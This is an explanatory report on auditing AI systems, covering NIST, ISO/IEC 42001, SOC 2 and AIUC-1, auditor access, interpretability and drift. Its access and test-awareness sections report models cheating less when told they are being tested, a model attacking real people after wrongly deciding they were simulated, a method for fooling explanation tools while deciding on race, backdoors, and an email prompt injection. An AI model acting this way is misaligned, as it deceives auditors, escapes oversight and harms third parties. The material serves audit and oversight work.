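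The monitoring practices also let an auditor check an organisation's behaviour by reading its documents. If the organisation has written down how much drift it will accept, the auditor can compare that limit with the monitoring results and the log of corrections. An organisation that exceeded its own limit for six months and did nothing has failed this check.

So the complaint applies more to how auditors use GAO's framework than to the framework itself, though it still partly applies to the framework. The procedure in practice 3.3 covers individual components. For the system as a whole, under practice 3.7, auditors judge whether the organisation's own tests were sufficient. This is the indirect verification that Lam and colleagues favour, and it can miss faults that the organisation never tested for. Running test cases also requires access and technical skill that many audit offices do not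 have.

Public auditors can choose to report on how an AI system behaves. The New York City Comptroller, a separate official from the state Comptroller, examined an online services portal on which the city had spent $100 million. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* dealt mostly with project management and contracts, but it also found that the portal's AI chatbot appeared "unable to provide accurate or consistent information".

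## Risk management standards and certificates

Auditors use the frameworks in the previous section to decide what to ask. Their criteria also come from documents written to guide organisations in managing AI. A supplier can hold several certificates and reports. Fieldguide sells accounting firms AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. By May 2026 it had a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, a SOC 2 report from an accountant, and a newer certificate, AIUC-1, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

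Such a collection does not prove that the agents are safe, although a customer might take it as proof. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and SOC 2 covers the controls over its information systems. Of the three, only AIUC-1 requires outsiders to test how an agent behaves. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST framework is the most general of these documents.

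### The NIST framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. It is voluntary, covers every industry, and applies to organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST does not certify anyone against it.

The first part of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. The second part sets out four "functions", which NIST divides into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories. Take the bank with the loan-screening assistant again:

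- **Govern** covers the whole organisation. The bank sets its policies on AI, decides who can approve a system, and keeps an inventory.
- **Map** covers the context of one system. The bank records what the assistant is for and whom it could harm, such as a creditworthy applicant whom it wrongly rejects.
- **Measure** covers testing. The bank finds out how often those wrongful rejections happen.
- **Manage** covers the response. The bank decides whether to fix the assistant, accept the risk or withdraw the product.

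Most subcategories are a sentence long, so an auditor has to do a fair amount of work to turn one into a test. Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have ways to override or switch off an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and the people responsible should understand their role. If the bank produced a policy that repeated this wording, it would not show that the bank had done either.

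The auditor needs a more specific criterion, for example that a named manager can send all applications back to human staff within 15 minutes. The auditor would check that the manager has the access rights to do this, then ask for the record of the last drill. If the manager switched the assistant off at 10:00 and the system's log shows its last decision at 10:07, the bank meets the criterion. If the log shows the assistant still rejecting applicants at 14:30, perhaps because a second copy was running in another branch, the bank fails the criterion and the auditor records a finding.

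NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions and documents for each subcategory, but the bank or the auditor has to choose the 15-minute figure in this example. Two auditors could therefore apply the same subcategory and reach opposite conclusions. A supplier's claim to be "aligned with NIST" conveys very little unless the supplier also provides the criteria and the evidence.

### The generative AI profile

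In July 2024 NIST published a "profile" that applies the framework to generative AI. The profile lists 12 risks that the technology creates or makes worse. One is "confabulation", in which a system confidently states something false. Others include help with making weapons, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement, overreliance on a system, and faults in components from other suppliers.

The profile then suggests about 200 actions, each tied to a subcategory of the main framework. One is to verify the sources and citations in a system's output, before launch and during use. An auditor could take 200 of a chatbot's answers, open every document they cite, and count the answers that the documents fail to support. If 12 answers are unsupported, the error rate in the sample is 6 per cent.

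This fills some of the gap that GAO's framework left on generative AI. But NIST doesn't specify whether 6 per cent is acceptable, and organisations can choose which suggested actions to take. The profile also covers what AI systems write in much more detail than what agents do, which is a growing weakness now that companies let agents send messages and change records.

### Where the revision stands

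The framework is due to change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work in a March presentation. In June, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", and no replacement appears to have come out since. NIST's topic page for AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which uses the US government's new name for the technology, still listed the framework after an update on 30 September.

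Vendors have used version numbers that NIST had not issued. For example, RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) acknowledges in its text that NIST had not issued a version 1.1. An auditor who finds "1.1" or "2.0" in a company's policy should ask to see the document it refers to.

Similar deletions from the generative AI profile could weaken or remove two of its 12 risks as audit criteria: "information integrity", which includes misinformation, and environmental impacts. NIST's deletions would not change a lender's duties under anti-discrimination law. For now, an audit report that relies on the framework should name the version and list the subcategories.

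NIST is also adding narrower guides. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and it has been working on a cybersecurity profile (the *Cyber AI Profile*) and a report on monitoring AI after launch.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike the NIST framework, it contains requirements against which an outside body can certify an organisation. The requirements cover the organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it directs its development or use of AI.

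The standard has ten clauses. The first three cover scope, references and definitions, and the requirements are in the other seven:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the management system covers and whose interests matter |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks, choose how to treat them, and assess effects on people and society |
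| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when needed |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and report to senior management |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes |

Annex A contains 38 controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct particular failures. They cover areas such as testing, event logs, data quality and suppliers. One is a process for recording where data came from, which CISA could have used for its privacy tool.

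Not all the controls are compulsory. An organisation assesses its risks, then decides which controls it needs, adding its own where Annex A falls short. It records these decisions in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. The bank, for example, might leave out a control on reporting problems to outsiders because only its own staff use the assistant. An auditor ought to question that reason, because the assistant's mistakes can still affect applicants who never use it.

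Customers should ask for this statement and for the certificate's scope. A certificate for "the development of customer service software" does not cover a loan model elsewhere in the same company.

### How certification works

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard's requirements. The initial audit has two stages. Auditors first review the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second stage, in which they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documents. The organisation must correct any serious failure before it receives the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller "surveillance" audit and carry out a full audit before renewal.

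Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers also look for accreditation, formal recognition that a certifying body is competent and impartial. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, a firm that ANAB accredited in May 2025.

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certifying management systems, including rules on what auditors need to know about AI. The first certifying bodies were accredited before it was published. A buyer could reasonably ask whether the body that issued an early certificate has since moved to the new requirements, though the timing alone doesn't make the certificate bad.

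### A certified bank with an unfair model

Suppose the bank's policy is to test its loan assistant every quarter and to act if the share of creditworthy applicants it rejects differs between two groups by more than 10 percentage points. In the latest test, the assistant rejected 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 14 per cent in the other. The gap is 9 points, so the risk committee notes the result and takes no action.

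A certification auditor who samples the records for that quarter may well find nothing wrong, because the test took place on time, the right people saw the result, and senior management had approved the limit. Yet creditworthy people in the second group are nearly three times as likely to be refused credit. Another bank with a limit of 2 points would have had to act on the same result, and it would hold the same certificate.

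The standard does give the auditor some grounds for objecting. The bank has to assess the assistant's effects on individuals, and a limit that ignored those effects or the law could lead to a finding. But the auditor would judge the bank's reasoning and would not normally run the model. The bank could also replace the model a week after the audit and keep its certificate, provided it followed its own procedures.

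Even Nexurion, a vendor with every reason to praise the standard, says on its page *ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* that the certificate is "not proof a model is safe". The certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which European bodies are writing separate standards. It does offer some confidence that the bank looks for problems and that someone is responsible for them.

### SOC 2

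Companies that entrust data to a software supplier often ask for a SOC 2 report. A licensed accountant writes it under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The supplier's managers describe their system, and the accountant then gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

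The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always included, and the supplier chooses whether to add the others. To test a control over software changes, the accountant might take 25 changes from the period and check that someone tested and approved each one. If one change lacked approval, the accountant would list it in the report as an exception, which a customer who saw only a logo would miss.

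OneMeta, which sells AI translation software, has a Type 2 report that covers its Verbum Suite from August to October 2024 under the security criteria. The report includes exceptions and management's responses to them. A hospital could use a report like this to check whether the supplier restricts access to its systems, but not whether the software confuses "hypertension" with "hypotension", because the security criteria don't cover translation accuracy. The processing integrity criteria are more relevant to accuracy, but an accountant applying them would work largely from the supplier's own specifications.

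The current criteria date from 2017, with supporting guidance from 2022, and none is specific to AI. They can still cover AI indirectly. For example, if a supplier promises not to train models on its customers' data, it can describe the controls behind that promise and the accountant can test them. But a supplier can get a clean report that barely covers its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security controls, therefore advises auditors of AI applications to check whether AI-specific risks were in the scope of any SOC 2 report they receive.

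In October 2026, the AICPA proposed an update to its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds AI to the "points of focus", the notes that explain what each criterion might involve. The new points cover AI governance, model monitoring, training data, automated decisions and the disclosure of AI-generated outputs. They also cover prompt manipulation, in which someone uses crafted text to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the update will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although accountants may adopt it earlier.

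This is an improvement, but probably a smaller one than it sounds. The existing criteria do not require an accountant to assess every point of focus. If that rule stays, a supplier could receive a clean report under the new criteria even if no one has tried to manipulate its model.

O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA is also consulting on new criteria for the supplier's description of its system. This second proposal may help readers more, because if suppliers had to state where they use AI, customers could at least see what the accountant had left out. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA has separately given its peer reviewers guidance on quality risks in SOC 2 work.

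### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The society controls cover misuse such as cyberattacks and threats to national security.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it close any gaps. AIUC then tests the agents for false statements, data leaks, unsafe use of tools, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms.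 The article is more useful for its description of the process than for its praise, because Sigman works for Schellman, which sells these audits.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Auditors review the company's operational, legal and technical controls once a year. This schedule suits agents much better than a three-year certificate, since a supplier may change the underlying model several times a year. The standard also changes every quarter, so a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to.

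CPA Practice Advisor reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. If an agent resisted all of 3,000 attacks, and those attacks were a random sample of what it would meet in use, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that met 50,000 attacks a year could still fail up to about 50 times.

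Real attackers, though, look for whatever still works, so their attacks are not a random sample. NIST warned in its March presentation that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Sigman also gives no maximum failure rate for passing the assessment, so the passing mark is again an open question.

Another difficulty is that AIUC maintains the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents and sells insurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that when an evaluator has helped to design the controls under review, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". Desai was writing about audits of AI developers in general, but the point applies quite well to AIUC-1, for which Schellman was the first authorised auditor. Having a separate firm do the final audit helps, but BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational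 controls, which leaves the technical tests with AIUC.

An insurer that pays when an agent fails has a good reason to test it properly, but a company that earns money from certificates also has a reason to issue them. Knowing how many certified agents AIUC insures, and how much of the loss it would bear itself, would help show which incentive is stronger.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported their claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" is somewhat overstated, and both organisations have an interest in the product. The combination still makes sense, because accountants are good at checking whether a control operated all year, while AIUC's tests can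 show what an agent does under attack. Readers should check whether the accountant's opinion covers those tests or only the controls around them.

### Comparing the four

| | What the assessor examines | Who does it | How often | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Whatever the organisation or its auditor selects | The organisation, or an auditor it chooses | No fixed schedule | Little, without the criteria and evidence |
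| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system for AI | A certifying body, ideally an accredited one | Full audit every three years, smaller ones yearly | The organisation has a working process for managing AI within the stated scope |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a described information system | A licensed accountant | Usually yearly | The controls met the chosen criteria, apart from any exceptions |
| AIUC-1 | Particular agents and the controls around them | AIUC for the tests, an authorised auditor for the controls | Tests quarterly, controls yearly | The agent did well enough in recent tests to satisfy the scheme |

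Suppose the bank replaces its assistant with an agent that reads applicants' emails. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward someone else's file, and the agent obeys. AIUC-1 is the most likely of the four to have caught this, because its testers try such attacks. A SOC 2 accountant could have found every access control in order, since the agent had permission to open both files. An ISO auditor might have found the risk already listed in the bank's register, with a plan to address it the following year.

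AIUC-1 is less help if the agent instead wrongly rejects too many applicants from one group. None of its six areas is devoted to fairness, although its tests for harmful outputs may touch on it. The SOC 2 security criteria don't cover fairness, and ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves the bank to set the limit. An auditor using the NIST framework could test for fairness, but would first have to choose the relevant subcategory and decide how large a gap between groups is too large. A bank that held all three documents and had followed NIST's guidance might still need the kind of direct testing that Relman Colfax did at Upstart.

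## Opacity and what auditors are allowed to see

Relman Colfax could test Upstart's model directly because Upstart had agreed to let it. Outside auditors often get much less access. Even with full access, nobody can read the numbers in a large neural network the way an accountant reads a ledger. According to GAO, a system can be a "black box" either because its inner workings are very hard to understand or because the vendor won't reveal them for commercial reasons.

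### Secrecy and complexity

Suppose the bank with the loan-screening assistant switches to a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Anyone who saw its 12 weights could work out a score by hand, but the vendor treats the weights as a trade secret. The remedy would be a contract or law requiring the vendor to disclose them. Fortune (2021) reported that GAO planned to require government vendors to disclose their training data for its audits.

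Now suppose the bank uses a language model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models whose developers publish at least some of these details. An auditor can read all the weights, but can't tell from billions of numbers why the model rejected a particular applicant. This problem needs a technical remedy, either good tests and tools for analysing the model's internals or a simpler model.

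Many commercial AI systems are hard to audit both because they are complex and because vendors deny auditors access. Disclosure does little about the complexity, and better tools don't help an auditor who can't get access to the system. Competition is also making companies more secretive about their data and designs.

### Four degrees of access

| What the auditor gets | A question this can answer about the bank's assistant | A question it leaves open |
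|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the decision change if only the applicant's sex changes? | Is there a rare failure that nobody has triggered yet? |
| Queries with internal scores | How close was this rejection to an approval? | What in the model produced the score? |
| Weights and activations | Does the model internally represent the applicant's ethnicity? | Where did the training data come from? |
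| Documents, training data and staff | Did the developer know about the problem? | How does the finished model behave? |

An auditor with query access, often called black-box access, can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this, because it produces evidence about the model people will encounter. This matters because the same training data can lead to many different models, some much fairer or more accurate than others. Query access also exposes no code, works on any type of model, and lets the auditor test situations that have not come up yet.

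Querying a model can show that a fault exists much more easily than it can show that none does. If a loan application had just 30 yes-or-no fields, there would be more than a billion possible applications, and a million queries would cover less than 0.1 per cent of them. That sample is large enough to estimate an average error rate, but not to find one combination that makes the model fail.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds that queries are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. An auditor limited to queries also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is safe or a filter is blocking its harmful answers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without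 fixing the underlying flaw.

To decide how many queries an auditor needs, and when queries aren't enough, Cen and Alur suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose the bank's assistant must wrongly reject fewer than 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants, and it rejects 3 out of 100 creditworthy applicants in a test. If its true rate were exactly 5 per cent, the auditor would see three or fewer rejections about a quarter of the time. So the bank passes if the auditor must presume that the system complies, but fails if the bank has to prove compliance. With 30 rejections out of 1,000, it would pass either way. Once a regulator has set the presumption and the tolerable risk of error, a statistician can work out what evidence the auditor needs, and the auditor can ask for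 the access required to collect it.

### Scores, weights and activations

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, but users normally see only the piece it picks. Auditors can test a model more precisely if they can see these probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "approve" to a forged application. An auditor who submitted the forgery 100 times would almost certainly see 100 rejections, but one who could see the probabilities would spot the risk immediately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as "grey-box" access, along with other limited views of a model's internals.

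The term "grey-box access" can be misleading. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean having the logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's weights. A company that deploys someone else's model typically has this level of access. For example, a bank that uses such a model as an assistant could show its auditor every instruction it gave the assistant and every decision that came back, but not the weights, because it doesn't have them. An audit report that mentions grey-box access should therefore list what the auditor saw.

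White-box access covers the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and follow them towards inputs that cause a failure instead of guessing. Text is harder to search this way than images, since a word can't change by a tiny amount, but some methods work around this.

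The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or retrain it slightly. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. If a developer reports that its model can't help with fraud, fine-tuning can reveal whether the ability is missing or only suppressed. The difference matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or when someone might steal it.

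Auditors without such access to a closed model can sometimes develop attacks on open models and then try them on the closed one. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. The method helps find faults, but an attack that fails to transfer is weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

### Documents, training data and staff

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built and deployed a system. An auditor can combine it with any other kind of access. It is often the only way to find out why a system behaves as it does.

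Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could at least have asked the company to justify the weighting, which outsiders sending queries would have had a hard time finding.

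Training data can be just as revealing. Researchers who examined widely used data sets found hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. But an auditor who has only the data and the formula can't establish how the finished model behaves, and so can do little more than raise suspicions.

Casper and colleagues want deep access for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary. They disagree less than it seems, because Cen and Alur want a standard procedure that works across many systems, and they accept that queries can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. A large set of realistic test applications plus the developer's documents might well be enough to audit the bank's assistant, but would not be enough for a model that might help someone build a weapon, where one missed capability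 could be disastrous.

### What documents prove

A model card or datasheet is the developer's own account of its work. It records what the developer claimed, which is useful if a claim later turns out to be false, but it doesn't prove that the claims are true. An error rate of 4 per cent in a model card is an assertion until someone reruns the test, or at least checks which version the developer tested and on what data.

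An accurate statement can also mislead. Developers often publish a single "knowledge cutoff", the date of the latest material in a language model's training data. Cen and Alur point out that one date can hide large differences between subjects, so a model with a recent cutoff might still have out-of-date knowledge of tax law.

Logs are usually better evidence, because a system records them automatically before anyone knows what an auditor will ask. But the company chooses what to log, and its staff may be able to delete entries. The auditor should look for gaps in the log and compare it with records that someone else holds. At the bank, the auditor could match logged rejections against letters that applicants received.

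GAO's own work on facial recognition relied on what agencies reported about themselves. According to Fortune, the US Probation Office told GAO that it had not used Clearview AI's software during a certain period, but internal Clearview data seen by BuzzFeed News contradicted this.

Charnock and colleagues grade how much a developer discloses about its internal tests. At the minimum, the developer only makes assertions. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that its own findings did not contradict METR's. A developer that discloses more also gives its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. With full disclosure, the auditor gets complete reports and transcripts. Without these, the auditor is unlikely to notice, for instance, that the developer never tested what the model could do with its safeguards off.

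### Explaining a single decision

People rejected by a system often want to know why, and some laws entitle them to an explanation. A common method is feature attribution, which divides responsibility for a decision among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant scores 60 and one applicant scores 42. An attribution tool might attribute a loss of 15 points to her debts, a loss of 5 to her short job history, a gain of 2 to her income, and nothing to her sex. These add up to the 18-point difference.

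Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, produce such figures using queries alone. The tool makes many altered copies of the application, changing some of the values, and records the system's output for each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum, *g*, that imitates the system, *f*, on applications similar to the real one. In symbols, it minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where x′ stands for each altered copy, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The weights in *g* become the explanation. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, and SHAP derives them from game theory.

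*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this procedure. The altered copies tend not to look like real data. For example, an altered application might describe a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such copies and used it to build a system that decided purely on race or sex when the input looked real, but on something harmless when the input looked like one of the tool's copies.

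Researchers tested this on data about criminal defendants in Florida, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or sex as important, even though the models used nothing else to decide real cases. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, including *SHLIME* (2025).

The trick requires deliberate deceit, and an auditor has other ways to catch it. If the auditor takes real applications and changes only the sex, most will still look real, so the detector will probably not flag them and the decisions will change. An auditor who can read the code may simply find the detector. But attribution tools can mislead even without deceit, because they do not reliably identify what caused a decision. Asking a language model to explain itself is no better. Casper and colleagues note that the reasons it gives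 tend not to match how it reached its answer.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internals. One of their simpler tools is a probe, a small classifier that an auditor trains on the model's activations. Suppose the bank's assistant never receives applicants' ethnicity. The auditor could run 1,000 applications from people whose ethnicity is on record, half from each of two groups, and train a probe to guess the group from the activations. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on new applications, the model has picked up information about ethnicity, perhaps from postcodes.

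Even if a probe can recover information from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. To check, the auditor can alter the relevant activations and see whether the model's decisions change. A probe that does no better than chance is more reassuring than a batch of unsuspicious answers, but the probe may have been too simple to find the information.

By 2026, developers were using interpretability tools to look for things a model does not write down. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic checked its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached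 that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.

An auditor who could only query the model could not have made that measurement. It still depends on a judge interpreting the output of imperfect tools, and nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly enough to rule out a particular failure. For now, interpretability is most useful for finding leads and checking specific suspicions.

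### Models that recognise a test

In 2024, Cen and Alur wrote that black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. This is reasonable for a scorecard, which works the same way whether or not it is being audited. It is no longer safe to assume for the most capable language models, which may behave differently during an audit.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes more generally that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

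The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model behaved any differently. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including in ordinary use, might behave equally well everywhere. An auditor needs to know whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing on this for Mythos 5.2.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. An auditor who ran only the version with that line would have reported about a fifth of the cheating rate found without it.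 The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. Bad behaviour should still count, even if the model seems to believe that nothing in the test is real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

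Auditors can respond by running the same test with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did, and reporting the difference. They can also compare test results with logs from real use, which is another reason to ask for the logs. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but probably less each year. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that oversight depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

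### The case against deep access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. The training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable secret. Outsiders can infer parts of a model's design from its internal scores alone, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. If someone leaked the weights of a dangerous model, others could remove its safeguards, and nobody could take the copies back. Deep access also takes staff away from other work.

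Some companies have overstated this argument. Casper and colleagues report that Google claimed, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated, and most of the evidence since then has gone against it.

Most of the proposed remedies let auditors examine a model without taking a copy. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run analyses through a controlled interface. Alternatively, it can give them a mock model and mock data to develop tests on, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Controlled interfaces need careful design because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

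A lower-tech option is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of every file an auditor opens would further reduce the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. They concede that, without legal backing, developers may find it harder to hold visiting auditors to the rules than their own staff.

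Security concerns are a strong reason not to hand over copies of a model, but a fairly weak reason to refuse supervised access. Charnock and colleagues also propose matching access to risk. A minor update might need only queries and basic information, a large jump in capability would call for some access to the model's internals, and full access would be reserved for cases such as a release that depends on the evaluation's result. This seems sensible, but someone has to judge a model's risk before the evaluators have seen it, and at present that is usually the developer.

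Evaluators also need time to use their access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version evaluators tested may differ from the one the public gets.

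## Drift and how long an audit stays valid

An auditor's conclusion applies to one version of a system, under the conditions at the time of the test. Three kinds of change can make that conclusion wrong later.

The inputs can change. A supermarket scale that identifies fruit by camera might pass its tests on loose apples, then fail when the shop starts selling them in plastic bags. The right answer is still "apple", but the pictures no longer look like the ones in the training data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* calls this data drift.

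The relation between inputs and outcomes can change too. One expert at GAO's forum said that a system trained on traffic patterns in 2019 might not have been useful in 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic. It would have predicted the usual 8 a.m. traffic jam when there no longer was one. GAO calls this model drift and defines it as a change in the relation between inputs and "prediction outputs". The wording is a little loose, because the traffic has changed, while an unaltered model still makes the same predictions from the same inputs.

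Finally, someone can update the system. A voice assistant that set alarms correctly on Monday might get the time zone wrong after an overnight update. The new version could be better on average and still fail at the one task an auditor checked.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index to look for changes in the people a model scores. They sort applicants into score bands, then compare each band's share of applicants now (the actual share) with its share when developers built the model (the expected share):

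PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here Σ means the sum over all bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed contributes zero. If the share grows or shrinks, the two factors have the same sign, so their product is positive and any change increases the total.

At the bank with the loan-screening assistant, the shares of applicants with low, middle and high scores might move from 50/30/20 per cent to 30/30/40 per cent:

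| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is about 0.24. By convention, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. This bank would therefore investigate, but its index is just below the top threshold even though the share of high scorers has doubled. The index would be the same if the shares had moved in the opposite direction, so it can't show whether applicants have become safer or riskier.

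Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the thresholds to an example that Lewis published in 1994, and call them arbitrary because they don't depend on the number of applicants or bands. If the population hasn't changed, chance alone produces an average index of about the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. With 10 bands and 50 applicants that is 0.18, high enough to call for investigation under these thresholds. In their simulation, 24 per cent of such samples from an unchanged population reached 0.25.

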